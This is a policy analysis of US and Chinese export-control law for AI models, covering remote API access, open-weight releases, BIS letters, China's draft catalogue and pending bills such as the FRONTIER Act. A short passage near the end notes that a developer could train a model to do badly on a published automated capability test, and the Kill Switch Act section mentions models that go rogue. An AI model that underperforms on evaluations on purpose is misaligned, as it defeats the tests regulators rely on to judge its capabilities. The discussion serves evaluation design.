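The bill extends ECRA's penalties to people who unlawfully provide remote access. Its definition of remote access includes negligent access, although prosecutors in criminal cases would still have to prove the same state of mind as they do now. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about any regulations it planned, including their purpose and likely economic effect, but would not need the committees' approval. A letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so Commerce might be able to repeat what it did in June without telling the committees first.

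Members of the House were thinking mainly about chips. In the debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Bill Huizenga said that if a Chinese company cannot buy American technology, "you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, also mentioned tools for offensive cyber operations. He said the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text the House passed covers any foreign person, so BIS could use it to impose a worldwide requirement.

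The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no later step. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still arguing for it on 25 June, while the controls on Anthropic were in force. Congress often passes smaller measures as part of the annual defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export measures to it: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

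Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. The bill's House sponsor, Mike Lawler, took the same view, telling members that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo made the narrower claim that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, used the same word about ECRA when the senators introduced their version. This wording leaves open the possibility that current law already covers remote access without mentioning it.

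Members' views in 2026 are also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own record is a better argument against the June letter. BIS had already published three opinions and a rule that weigh against the letter when Congress passed ECRA, and Congress did not overrule them.

### What would settle the question

A court could settle whether remote use counts as an export if a case outlasted the government's order, but Legion's case did not. Even if one did, the judge might rule on a narrower point, such as whether the model was "technology".

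BIS could act sooner by amending the definition of "release" to include the use of a hosted model and withdrawing its three opinions. Developers would then know what BIS required of them, but they could still argue in court that ECRA does not allow it. BIS could instead confirm the opinions and apply its rule on services to known weapons programmes and military-intelligence users.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt about BIS's powers. BIS would still have to decide which models and which users needed a licence. If it required one for Chinese drone makers, the developer would have to refuse access to their engineers, which it could do only if it could identify them.

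## Published weights and foreign models

An identity check might keep the engineer in Shenzhen from using an American closed-weight model, but she could download a model with published weights instead. If that model did the job equally well, the American developer would have lost a customer and BIS would have gained nothing. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the government's reversal in June showed that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The reversal is weak evidence for this, because Lutnick lifted the order only after Anthropic had made commitments about its current and future models. But the objection that comparable capabilities are available elsewhere could apply to a finding about any single model.

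### When a substitute makes a control pointless

BIS's regulations include a foreign availability test for national security controls. A foreign item meets this test if its quality is comparable, buyers in the restricted country can get it, and there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

Published weights are easy to get and can be copied without limit, though a poorly equipped army may have to rely on a cloud company to run the model.

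Most of the disagreement is about how good the downloadable models are. According to a white paper from NSPC Batten (2025), a policy centre at the University of Virginia, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 matched or exceeded the best closed models on some benchmarks in January 2025, including a set of mathematics problems. Those results don't show that it could have helped anyone build a drone guidance system as well as the closed models could. In the CAISI example, the American model saved engineers 50 days, but that was only ten more than the best downloadable model saved, so the objection holds for the other 40.

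The Chinese army's best substitute for a controlled American model may be a closed Chinese model that nobody outside China can test. Chinese laboratories can give their army such models, so a comparison with published models may overstate what an American export control would deny the army.

### How long a control stays useful

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open-weight ones. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Hedlin adds that the gap is narrowing and that most of the capable open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese.

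Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, instead put the performance of the strongest open-weight models about 15% below that of closed systems. A percentage is less useful to an export official because it doesn't show when the open model will catch up. An average gap of 15% could also include some tasks on which the open model is just as good and others that it can't do at all.

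A gap in months gives a rough limit on how long a control on one closed model can work:

useful life ≈ gap − time from release to restriction

Suppose CAISI starts its drone experiment on the day of the model's release, the engineers working without the model need 100 days, and BIS then takes 20 days to decide. If open-weight models are four months behind, one catches up on about the day BIS acts. If they are seven months behind, the control is useful for about 90 days.

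CAISI could save a lot of time by testing the comparison groups in advance, since the engineers in them use either no model or a downloadable one. Only the 50-day test of the group using the new model would have to wait for that model. The control would then be useful for roughly 50 to 140 days, or 80 to 170 if the developer also gave CAISI access 30 days before release.

These figures are based on a gap measured on cyber tasks. The gap could be quite different for drone design or targeting, where results depend partly on military data that few AI companies have.

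A delay of a few months may still be useful. In cybersecurity, companies can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good open one. Defenders against a new type of drone would benefit less from the same delay, because they may have to design and build hardware. The delay would also barely affect an army that takes two years to approve new software, but it would matter more to one at war, which might use a new model within days.

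BIS could also restrict each new leading model, which would keep a foreign army several months behind for as long as the gap lasted. That would require a steady supply of findings, and American developers would repeatedly lose foreign sales.

Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but considers them unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open releases that developers worldwide adapt. However, its argument is about leadership in AI, which is a much larger aim than delaying one army by a few months.

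A control can also make foreign military work harder to see. If the Shenzhen engineer moves to an open-weight model on her own server, no developer can log her requests, refuse them or close her account. If the substitute adds only ten days to her work, American officials might reasonably prefer to keep her on the American service. This assumes that the developer would notice her and tell the government, and that she would enter a secret design into an American company's system. A careful intelligence service would forbid that, so the argument probably applies more to private suppliers and small armed groups than to the Chinese army.

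### Leaving export law by publishing

The published exclusion lets a developer take its own model out of export law by posting the weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that exemptions made the January 2025 rule largely symbolic, since open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen automatically qualified as published. That is slightly too strong, because the exclusion requires that people be free to pass the item on, and weights under a licence that forbids sharing might not qualify.

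Few companies with a leading closed model would publish it just to escape a licence requirement, because that would give away their main product. The exclusion matters more when a developer already planned to publish. Suppose CAISI tests a model a month before its planned open release and finds that it would halve the time a foreign army needs to design a guidance system. BIS could send the developer a letter requiring a licence to export the weights. The developer could answer that the weights stop being subject to the EAR once it posts them.

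BIS could reply that the weights are still unpublished when the developer starts to post them, and that posting makes them available abroad. But the regulations have no provision that treats posting AI model weights as an export, as the 1996 encryption rules did for code, so a letter from BIS would be a shaky basis for blocking an open release.

Amending the exclusion would be a better option, and the exception for gun files shows that BIS can write such an amendment. It could cover only weights that a named agency has found would give a foreign military a stated degree of uplift. Since the government would be stopping someone from publishing, BIS would have good reason to include the First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends.

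The best argument for acting before release is that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* acknowledges this but calls for extraordinary evidence before blocking a release. It supports doing so only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. American rules on use don't bind a foreign army, so a finding of military uplift could meet that condition fairly easily.

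The evidence would be harder to provide. Blocking a release only slightly better than models already online would protect very little, but if a leading laboratory published its best closed model, every foreign army with enough chips would catch up at once.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam's point about chokepoints implies that, once a developer has published a model, BIS should control something other than the file. The rules on military users work poorly here because they usually depend on what the exporter knows. NSPC Batten calls it nearly impossible to demonstrate knowledge of end use through code or changes to weights, and a developer that posts a model typically never learns who downloaded it.

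Export controls may be most useful when applied to the chips that laboratories need to train the next open-weight model. If chip controls delayed that model by three months, a control on a closed American model would stay useful for about three months longer. This is the main way that export law could widen the gap between closed American models and open-weight ones. The November 2026 rule on data centres may delay Chinese laboratories that rent chips abroad.

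Chip controls do much less to stop a small design team that has already downloaded a model. The team would need only a few servers, which hold far fewer chips than the November limit of roughly 760 H100s.

Export law can also apply to some private versions of published models. If an American contractor trains a published model further on drone data and keeps the new weights to itself, the exclusion does not cover those weights. BIS could require a licence for them by letter, and CAISI could test the adapted model separately from the original. This is worth doing because the adapted model may help an army much more than the published one.

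Skilled help is the last thing export controls can restrict. An American engineer who knowingly adapts an open-weight model for a Chinese missile programme probably needs a licence for the service, even though anyone can download the model. But BIS cannot stop Chinese engineers from doing the same work.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China is preparing its own controls on model exports. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

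China's draft export catalogue would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others, according to an interview with the commerce ministry's spokesperson in Xinhua's (新华网) *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Its main threshold for AI models is size, and it would restrict exports of those with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's (财新网) *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about a third of the threshold.

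DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by rank. A control based on rank would keep up with the frontier as models improve, whereas a fixed number of parameters goes out of date, as does the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

Some of the proposed bans depend on a system's purpose or training data. Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also lists models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the legal category for data Beijing considers most sensitive. The proposal would also ban technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

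China mentions military uses more directly than BIS did in its entry for weights, but none of these criteria requires a test of uplift. The ban on defence agents depends on what the developer built the agent for, so it would miss a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at planning air strikes.

The treatment of publication and remote access is close to that of the American rule.

| What the developer does | US rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
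|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own facilities abroad | No licence, if the site meets the security conditions | Automatic licence may be available |
| Lets foreign customers use it through an API | No new restriction | Outside the control |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed, unless the customer is based in a favoured country | Licence needed |

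China would not apply the control to technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. For future open releases, the spokesperson described a system in which companies could export almost as soon as they reported to the ministry. The ministry would still get notice of a release, which BIS does not get from an American developer. The ministry could also stop granting these licences automatically if it became worried about a particular model.

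China has taken the position on remote access that BIS held before its June letter. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and that use through an API, app or website falls outside the control on large models. If China adopts the draft unchanged, a foreign army could still use a restricted Chinese model through an ordinary account.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The commerce ministry also applied this requirement to exports already under way. It covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases where a foreign party takes over the technology's owner. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly what it is worth. They must judge for themselves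 whether their technology is on the list.

It is less clear whether a new open release needs registration. The announcement doesn't list open release among the cases, but an open licence permits use abroad, and the spokesperson described open-sourcing as a kind of technology export. A cautious developer with a model above the threshold would register.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. Registration remains compulsory until a final version of the catalogue takes effect.

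### What foreign availability means when both countries have controls

The spread of Chinese models depends partly on the Chinese government's choices. In August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China was embracing open models while putting equal emphasis on security and control, and had not yet decided how to balance them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for both open source and stronger awareness of risk. The October draft keeps open release easy but also prepares the legal means to make it harder.

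If Beijing did restrict new releases, an American control would become more useful against countries that depend on imported models. An Iranian drone maker, for example, would be limited to older published models unless China gave it a newer one. China could do so, because export controls let a government choose who receives a technology. The spokesperson has already promised easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

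Chinese export controls would not make American ones more effective against the Chinese army, which needs no export licence to use a Chinese model. American officials could therefore overestimate the value of joint controls if they looked only at how many models were available worldwide.

New restrictions in both the United States and China would also leave copies of already released models in circulation. Lawfare reports that, two days after the June letter, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city must have started work before the letter, but its model shows that a government without a leading laboratory can adapt and republish another developer's model.

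### Europe and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar, EU and British control lists in use in 2025 had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. CEPA's *Curbing Code*, written during the Biden administration, reported that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether AI needed export controls. European governments can already require a licence for some unlisted items if they expect a military use in a country under an arms embargo, so a finding of military uplift could lead to a restriction there without a new list entry.

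Adding model weights to the Wassenaar control lists would commit far more countries, but every member, including Russia, would have to agree, and China is not a member. The lists also exclude most software and technology in the public domain, so an entry for weights would have the same gap for published models as American law unless the members also changed that exclusion.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

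In summer 2026, American officials began to discuss restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American frontier models. Lawfare named Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, as a possible target. It also reported that officials were considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

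The officials' main complaint was that Chinese companies had copied closed American models by distilling them. That complaint does not depend on a finding that a Chinese model gives a foreign military any uplift.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft's cloud business can host them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that the industry campaign went too far. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

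That middle position makes sense for American developers, because the US government can require them to test a model before publishing it. It is much harder to apply to Moonshot, which can publish from Beijing without any American agency's approval.

The proposed measures would also do little to keep Chinese models away from foreign armies. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would restrict what others may send to the company, but it would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi, its model. Liability for hosting could lead American cloud companies to drop Kimi, but an army could still run it on its own servers. Listing Moonshot could slow its next model if the company needed American chips or software to train it. But if CAISI found that the current version helped Iranian engineers design better drones, BIS could not take back the copies they already had.

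## What a dedicated law on model release would change

Congress could fill some of these gaps by creating a power specifically for AI models that covers remote use and lets officials stop a release before anyone can download the weights. Members have proposed several such bills. When the Office of Rep. Lieu announced one in July 2026, it complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. But the most detailed bill would not help with a finding about conventional weapons.

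### Why courts rarely overturn export controls

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a draft of a new rule, take comments and explain their choices. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a judge can strike it down if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no good reason for it. ECRA exempts BIS from both the rulemaking procedure and this kind of court review, although the law's process for emerging technologies has its own comment period.

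A developer that receives an is-informed letter can appeal in writing to the under secretary who runs BIS, but the letter stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. An appeal against the June letter would presumably have gone to Kessler, whose boss, Lutnick, had signed the letter.

The developer can also sue, arguing that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA, but such cases are hard to win. A challenger who claims that an agency exceeded its powers has to show that the agency plainly violated a limit set by Congress. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected FedEx's claim that BIS had exceeded its powers under ECRA by holding carriers liable for shipments they did not know were illegal.

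Suppose BIS restricted a model because of CAISI's drone experiment, and the developer found that CAISI had put the better engineers in the group with the model. Under the ordinary rules, a judge might overturn the restriction for that reason alone. Under ECRA, the government would probably win, because relying on a bad test doesn't put a decision outside the government's powers. For the same reason, Legion's argument was weaker than it looked. A judge who doubted that remote use is an export could still have upheld the letter if the government's reading was arguable.

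The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by negotiating than by suing. That is sensible advice under these rules, but the next developer can't learn from a private settlement what the law requires.

### The bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal in the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, one of the four House members who questioned Lutnick about the June letter, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees. Lori Trahan has since revised it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, her version sets no binding federal safety standards. It would also leave in force stronger state laws, some of which the July text would override.

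Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, he had supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators there. Transformer reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, the government would have to rely mainly on existing law until the middle of 2028.

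The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to build the technical means to comply. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combines a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies.

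None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

The July FRONTIER Act names chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons as grounds for action, but not conventional weapons or military uplift. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, used a similar list of subjects for specialised models but also covered large general-purpose ones.

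How much the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would help address conventional uplift depends on which dangers they require evaluators to look for. If models needed approval before release, testers could finish their work before a foreign army got access. But a test like CAISI's drone experiment could delay a release by 50 days or more.

The Kill Switch Act is probably a poor fit for acting on findings of military uplift. Its sponsors describe it as a response to models that go rogue or have insufficient guardrails. A model that helps a foreign army because it is good at engineering may have neither problem.

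### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act addresses most of the procedural complaints about the June letter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) also describes private verifiers, which the government would license and the largest developers would have to hire.

| Question | Export law, by is-informed letter | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
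|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A risk that an item will reach certain foreign militaries, intelligence users or weapons programmes | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What is the standard? | The risk is "unacceptable", which the rules don't define | A foreseeable, material risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
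| Who assesses? | BIS, with help from CAISI or others if it wants it | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security; verifiers must report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Does it cover domestic use? | Only use by foreign nationals, and only if use counts as an export | Yes, including the developer's own use |
| Does the developer get notice? | Not before the letter | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the risk is too urgent |
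| Can the developer appeal? | To BIS itself, and to a court on narrow grounds | To the Secretary, who must hold a hearing and decide within 30 days; then to a court, once the order is final |
| Does the government publish its reasons? | It doesn't have to | Yes for final orders and for decisions to lift an order early, with redactions |
| How does the restriction end? | When the government lifts it | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, unless the Secretary renews the final order on a new finding |

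The order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons" and to particular channels of access. The Secretary could therefore restrict foreign customers' accounts without claiming that using a model is an export, although the developer would still have to work out which customers were foreign. The Secretary could also stop a developer from publishing weights, which export law probably can't do under the present exclusion. The developer could still bring a First Amendment claim.

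The bill's protections are weakest at the start, when the Secretary would issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issued a final order. Lutnick's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill he could have imposed them without publishing his reasons and lifted them before any ordinary court challenge was possible. He would have had to publish only the decision to lift them, and Legion, as a customer, would have been little better off.

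The bill also does not guarantee good testing. The Secretary must apply published methods before making a finding, but only if the department has published relevant ones. The section on emergency orders gives CAISI no role.

The time limits suit AI models well. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, close to the top of the earlier estimate that a control on one closed model stays useful for 50 to 140 days if CAISI tests its comparison groups in advance. By the time the Secretary had to justify a renewal, an open-weight model might well have caught up with the controlled model.

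### The drone-guidance finding under the bill

CAISI's engineers took half as long to design guidance for an attack drone when they had the model. The bill would apply if the developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The Secretary would then need to find a catastrophic risk. An ordinary attack drone is not a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, so helping someone design one does not count as such a risk. The definition also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder if a person did it. That does not apply here, because human engineers use the model to design the weapon and other people decide to use it. The finding would therefore give the Secretary no power to act, and a verifier who saw the same result would not have to report it.

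Under export law, BIS could at least send the developer a letter under the military-use rule if it had evidence that a Chinese drone maker was likely to use the model. The letter would clearly cover sending the weights to that company, but its legal basis would be much weaker if the company only used the model through an account.

The result changes if the drone is meant to spray a nerve agent. Help with releasing a chemical weapon is on the bill's list, and one attack could easily kill more than 50 people. If the risk were also imminent, the Secretary could limit access for unverified users everywhere, including in the United States. BIS could not do that with an export control.

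Under the bill, what other models can do may count for less than it would under an uplift test. The bill excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model). The Secretary could therefore perhaps restrict an American model for giving advice that a Chinese model already gives to anyone who downloads it. The developer would reply that the bill only covers help that is "not publicly available".

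The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so BIS could no longer send a letter for that reason. BIS could still send one about conventional weapons, which fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. Export law would therefore still govern most findings of military uplift.

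This division could cause problems in cases involving cyberattacks. Lutnick justified the June letter partly by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. An official who wanted to avoid the bill's hearings could give that reason again, and the developer would have to persuade a judge that the real reason was a catastrophic risk.

Congress could extend the bill to conventional military uplift, but it would have to change the bill's test of harm as well as add "conventional weapons" to the list. The current test of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident suits a nerve agent attack, but better drones or faster targeting might kill a few people at a time over hundreds of strikes. A more suitable test would measure how much the model adds to what a particular foreign force can already do. The test should also apply to smaller models. The bill lets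 officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, and a specialised military model could fall far below it.

### Licensing without rules

Conner argues at the Center for American Progress that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The administration wrote a voluntary framework and kept it secret, used export controls against one developer, and asked another to limit a release. In July, according to an Axios report he quotes, it gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. An ordinary licensing law would tell applicants what they had to show. Conner fears that without one, officials could secretly demand that a model give or avoid certain political answers before allowing its release.

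Rozenshtein calls the June directive a "standardless export letter". HSF Kramer add that company-specific letters make the rules volatile because officials can reverse them at short notice.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the concern is a foreign army. Evidence that a design bureau is trying to get a model may come from an intercepted message or an agent inside the bureau, and publishing it could cut off that source. Advance notice of a restriction could also leak, giving foreign users time to finish their work before it took effect. President Clinton relied on a similar need for secrecy when he ordered that encryption controls should not depend on whether comparable products were available abroad.

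These are good reasons to hide some evidence and to act without warning in an emergency, but not to hide the standard. BIS could announce that it will restrict any model that cuts the time needed to design drone guidance by a third, and still keep secret who has tried to use one. Foreign armies would learn from the announcement that such models are useful, but they can also learn that by trying them.

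A statute can also allow quick action. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could take effect as soon as the developer received it, with no prior notice if the risk was urgent enough. The bill also allows redactions for national security and a classified annex for Congress.

Its hearing procedure, though, would require the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no stated exception for classified material. To protect classified intelligence, officials might leave their best evidence out of the case or decide not to act. Congress could address this by letting lawyers with security clearances see that evidence on the developer's behalf.

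### A published entry based on tested capabilities

BIS could publish a standard for the whole industry without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, the agency could use 0Y521, the temporary category it used for image-analysis software in 2020.

An entry for drone guidance might cover the weights of any unpublished model that cuts design time for experienced guidance engineers by at least a third, compared with the best model they could download. BIS would have to name the task, the comparison model and the countries to which exports would need a licence. The category's one-year limit would suit a capability that open-weight models may soon match.

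Compared with a letter, such an entry would treat competitors equally and make favouritism easier to spot. Unlike a rule that counts training operations, it would also cover a small specialised model and leave out a huge one with little military value.

The main problem is measurement. An exporter has to know whether its product is on the list, and few companies could run CAISI's experiment themselves. CAISI would probably have to test models for them and issue results that BIS would accept.

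Small experiments would also leave many cases unclear. In the earlier example, engineers needed 60 days with the best downloadable model and 50 with the American one. Suppose there were 20 engineers in each group and their individual times had a standard deviation of 30 days. The margin of error on the difference would be about:

1.96 × 30 × √(2/20) ≈ 19 days

The true saving could then plausibly be anywhere from zero to 29 days. The threshold of a one-third saving would be 20 days, so CAISI could not tell whether the model had crossed it. Cutting the margin of error to five days would take about 277 engineers in each group, more than any agency is likely to recruit to test one model on one weapon.

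CAISI could use fewer engineers by giving each one several shorter tasks, or by using automated tests that it had checked against human results. Automated tests are cheaper and quicker to repeat, but a developer could train a model to do badly on a published one. BIS could therefore publish the capability being tested and the threshold but keep the exact problems secret.

A control list entry would not change the scope of export law. It could require a licence to send weights to Shenzhen, but BIS would still have to decide whether an engineer there can use the model through an account. A developer could also avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, unless BIS also amended the exclusion for published information.
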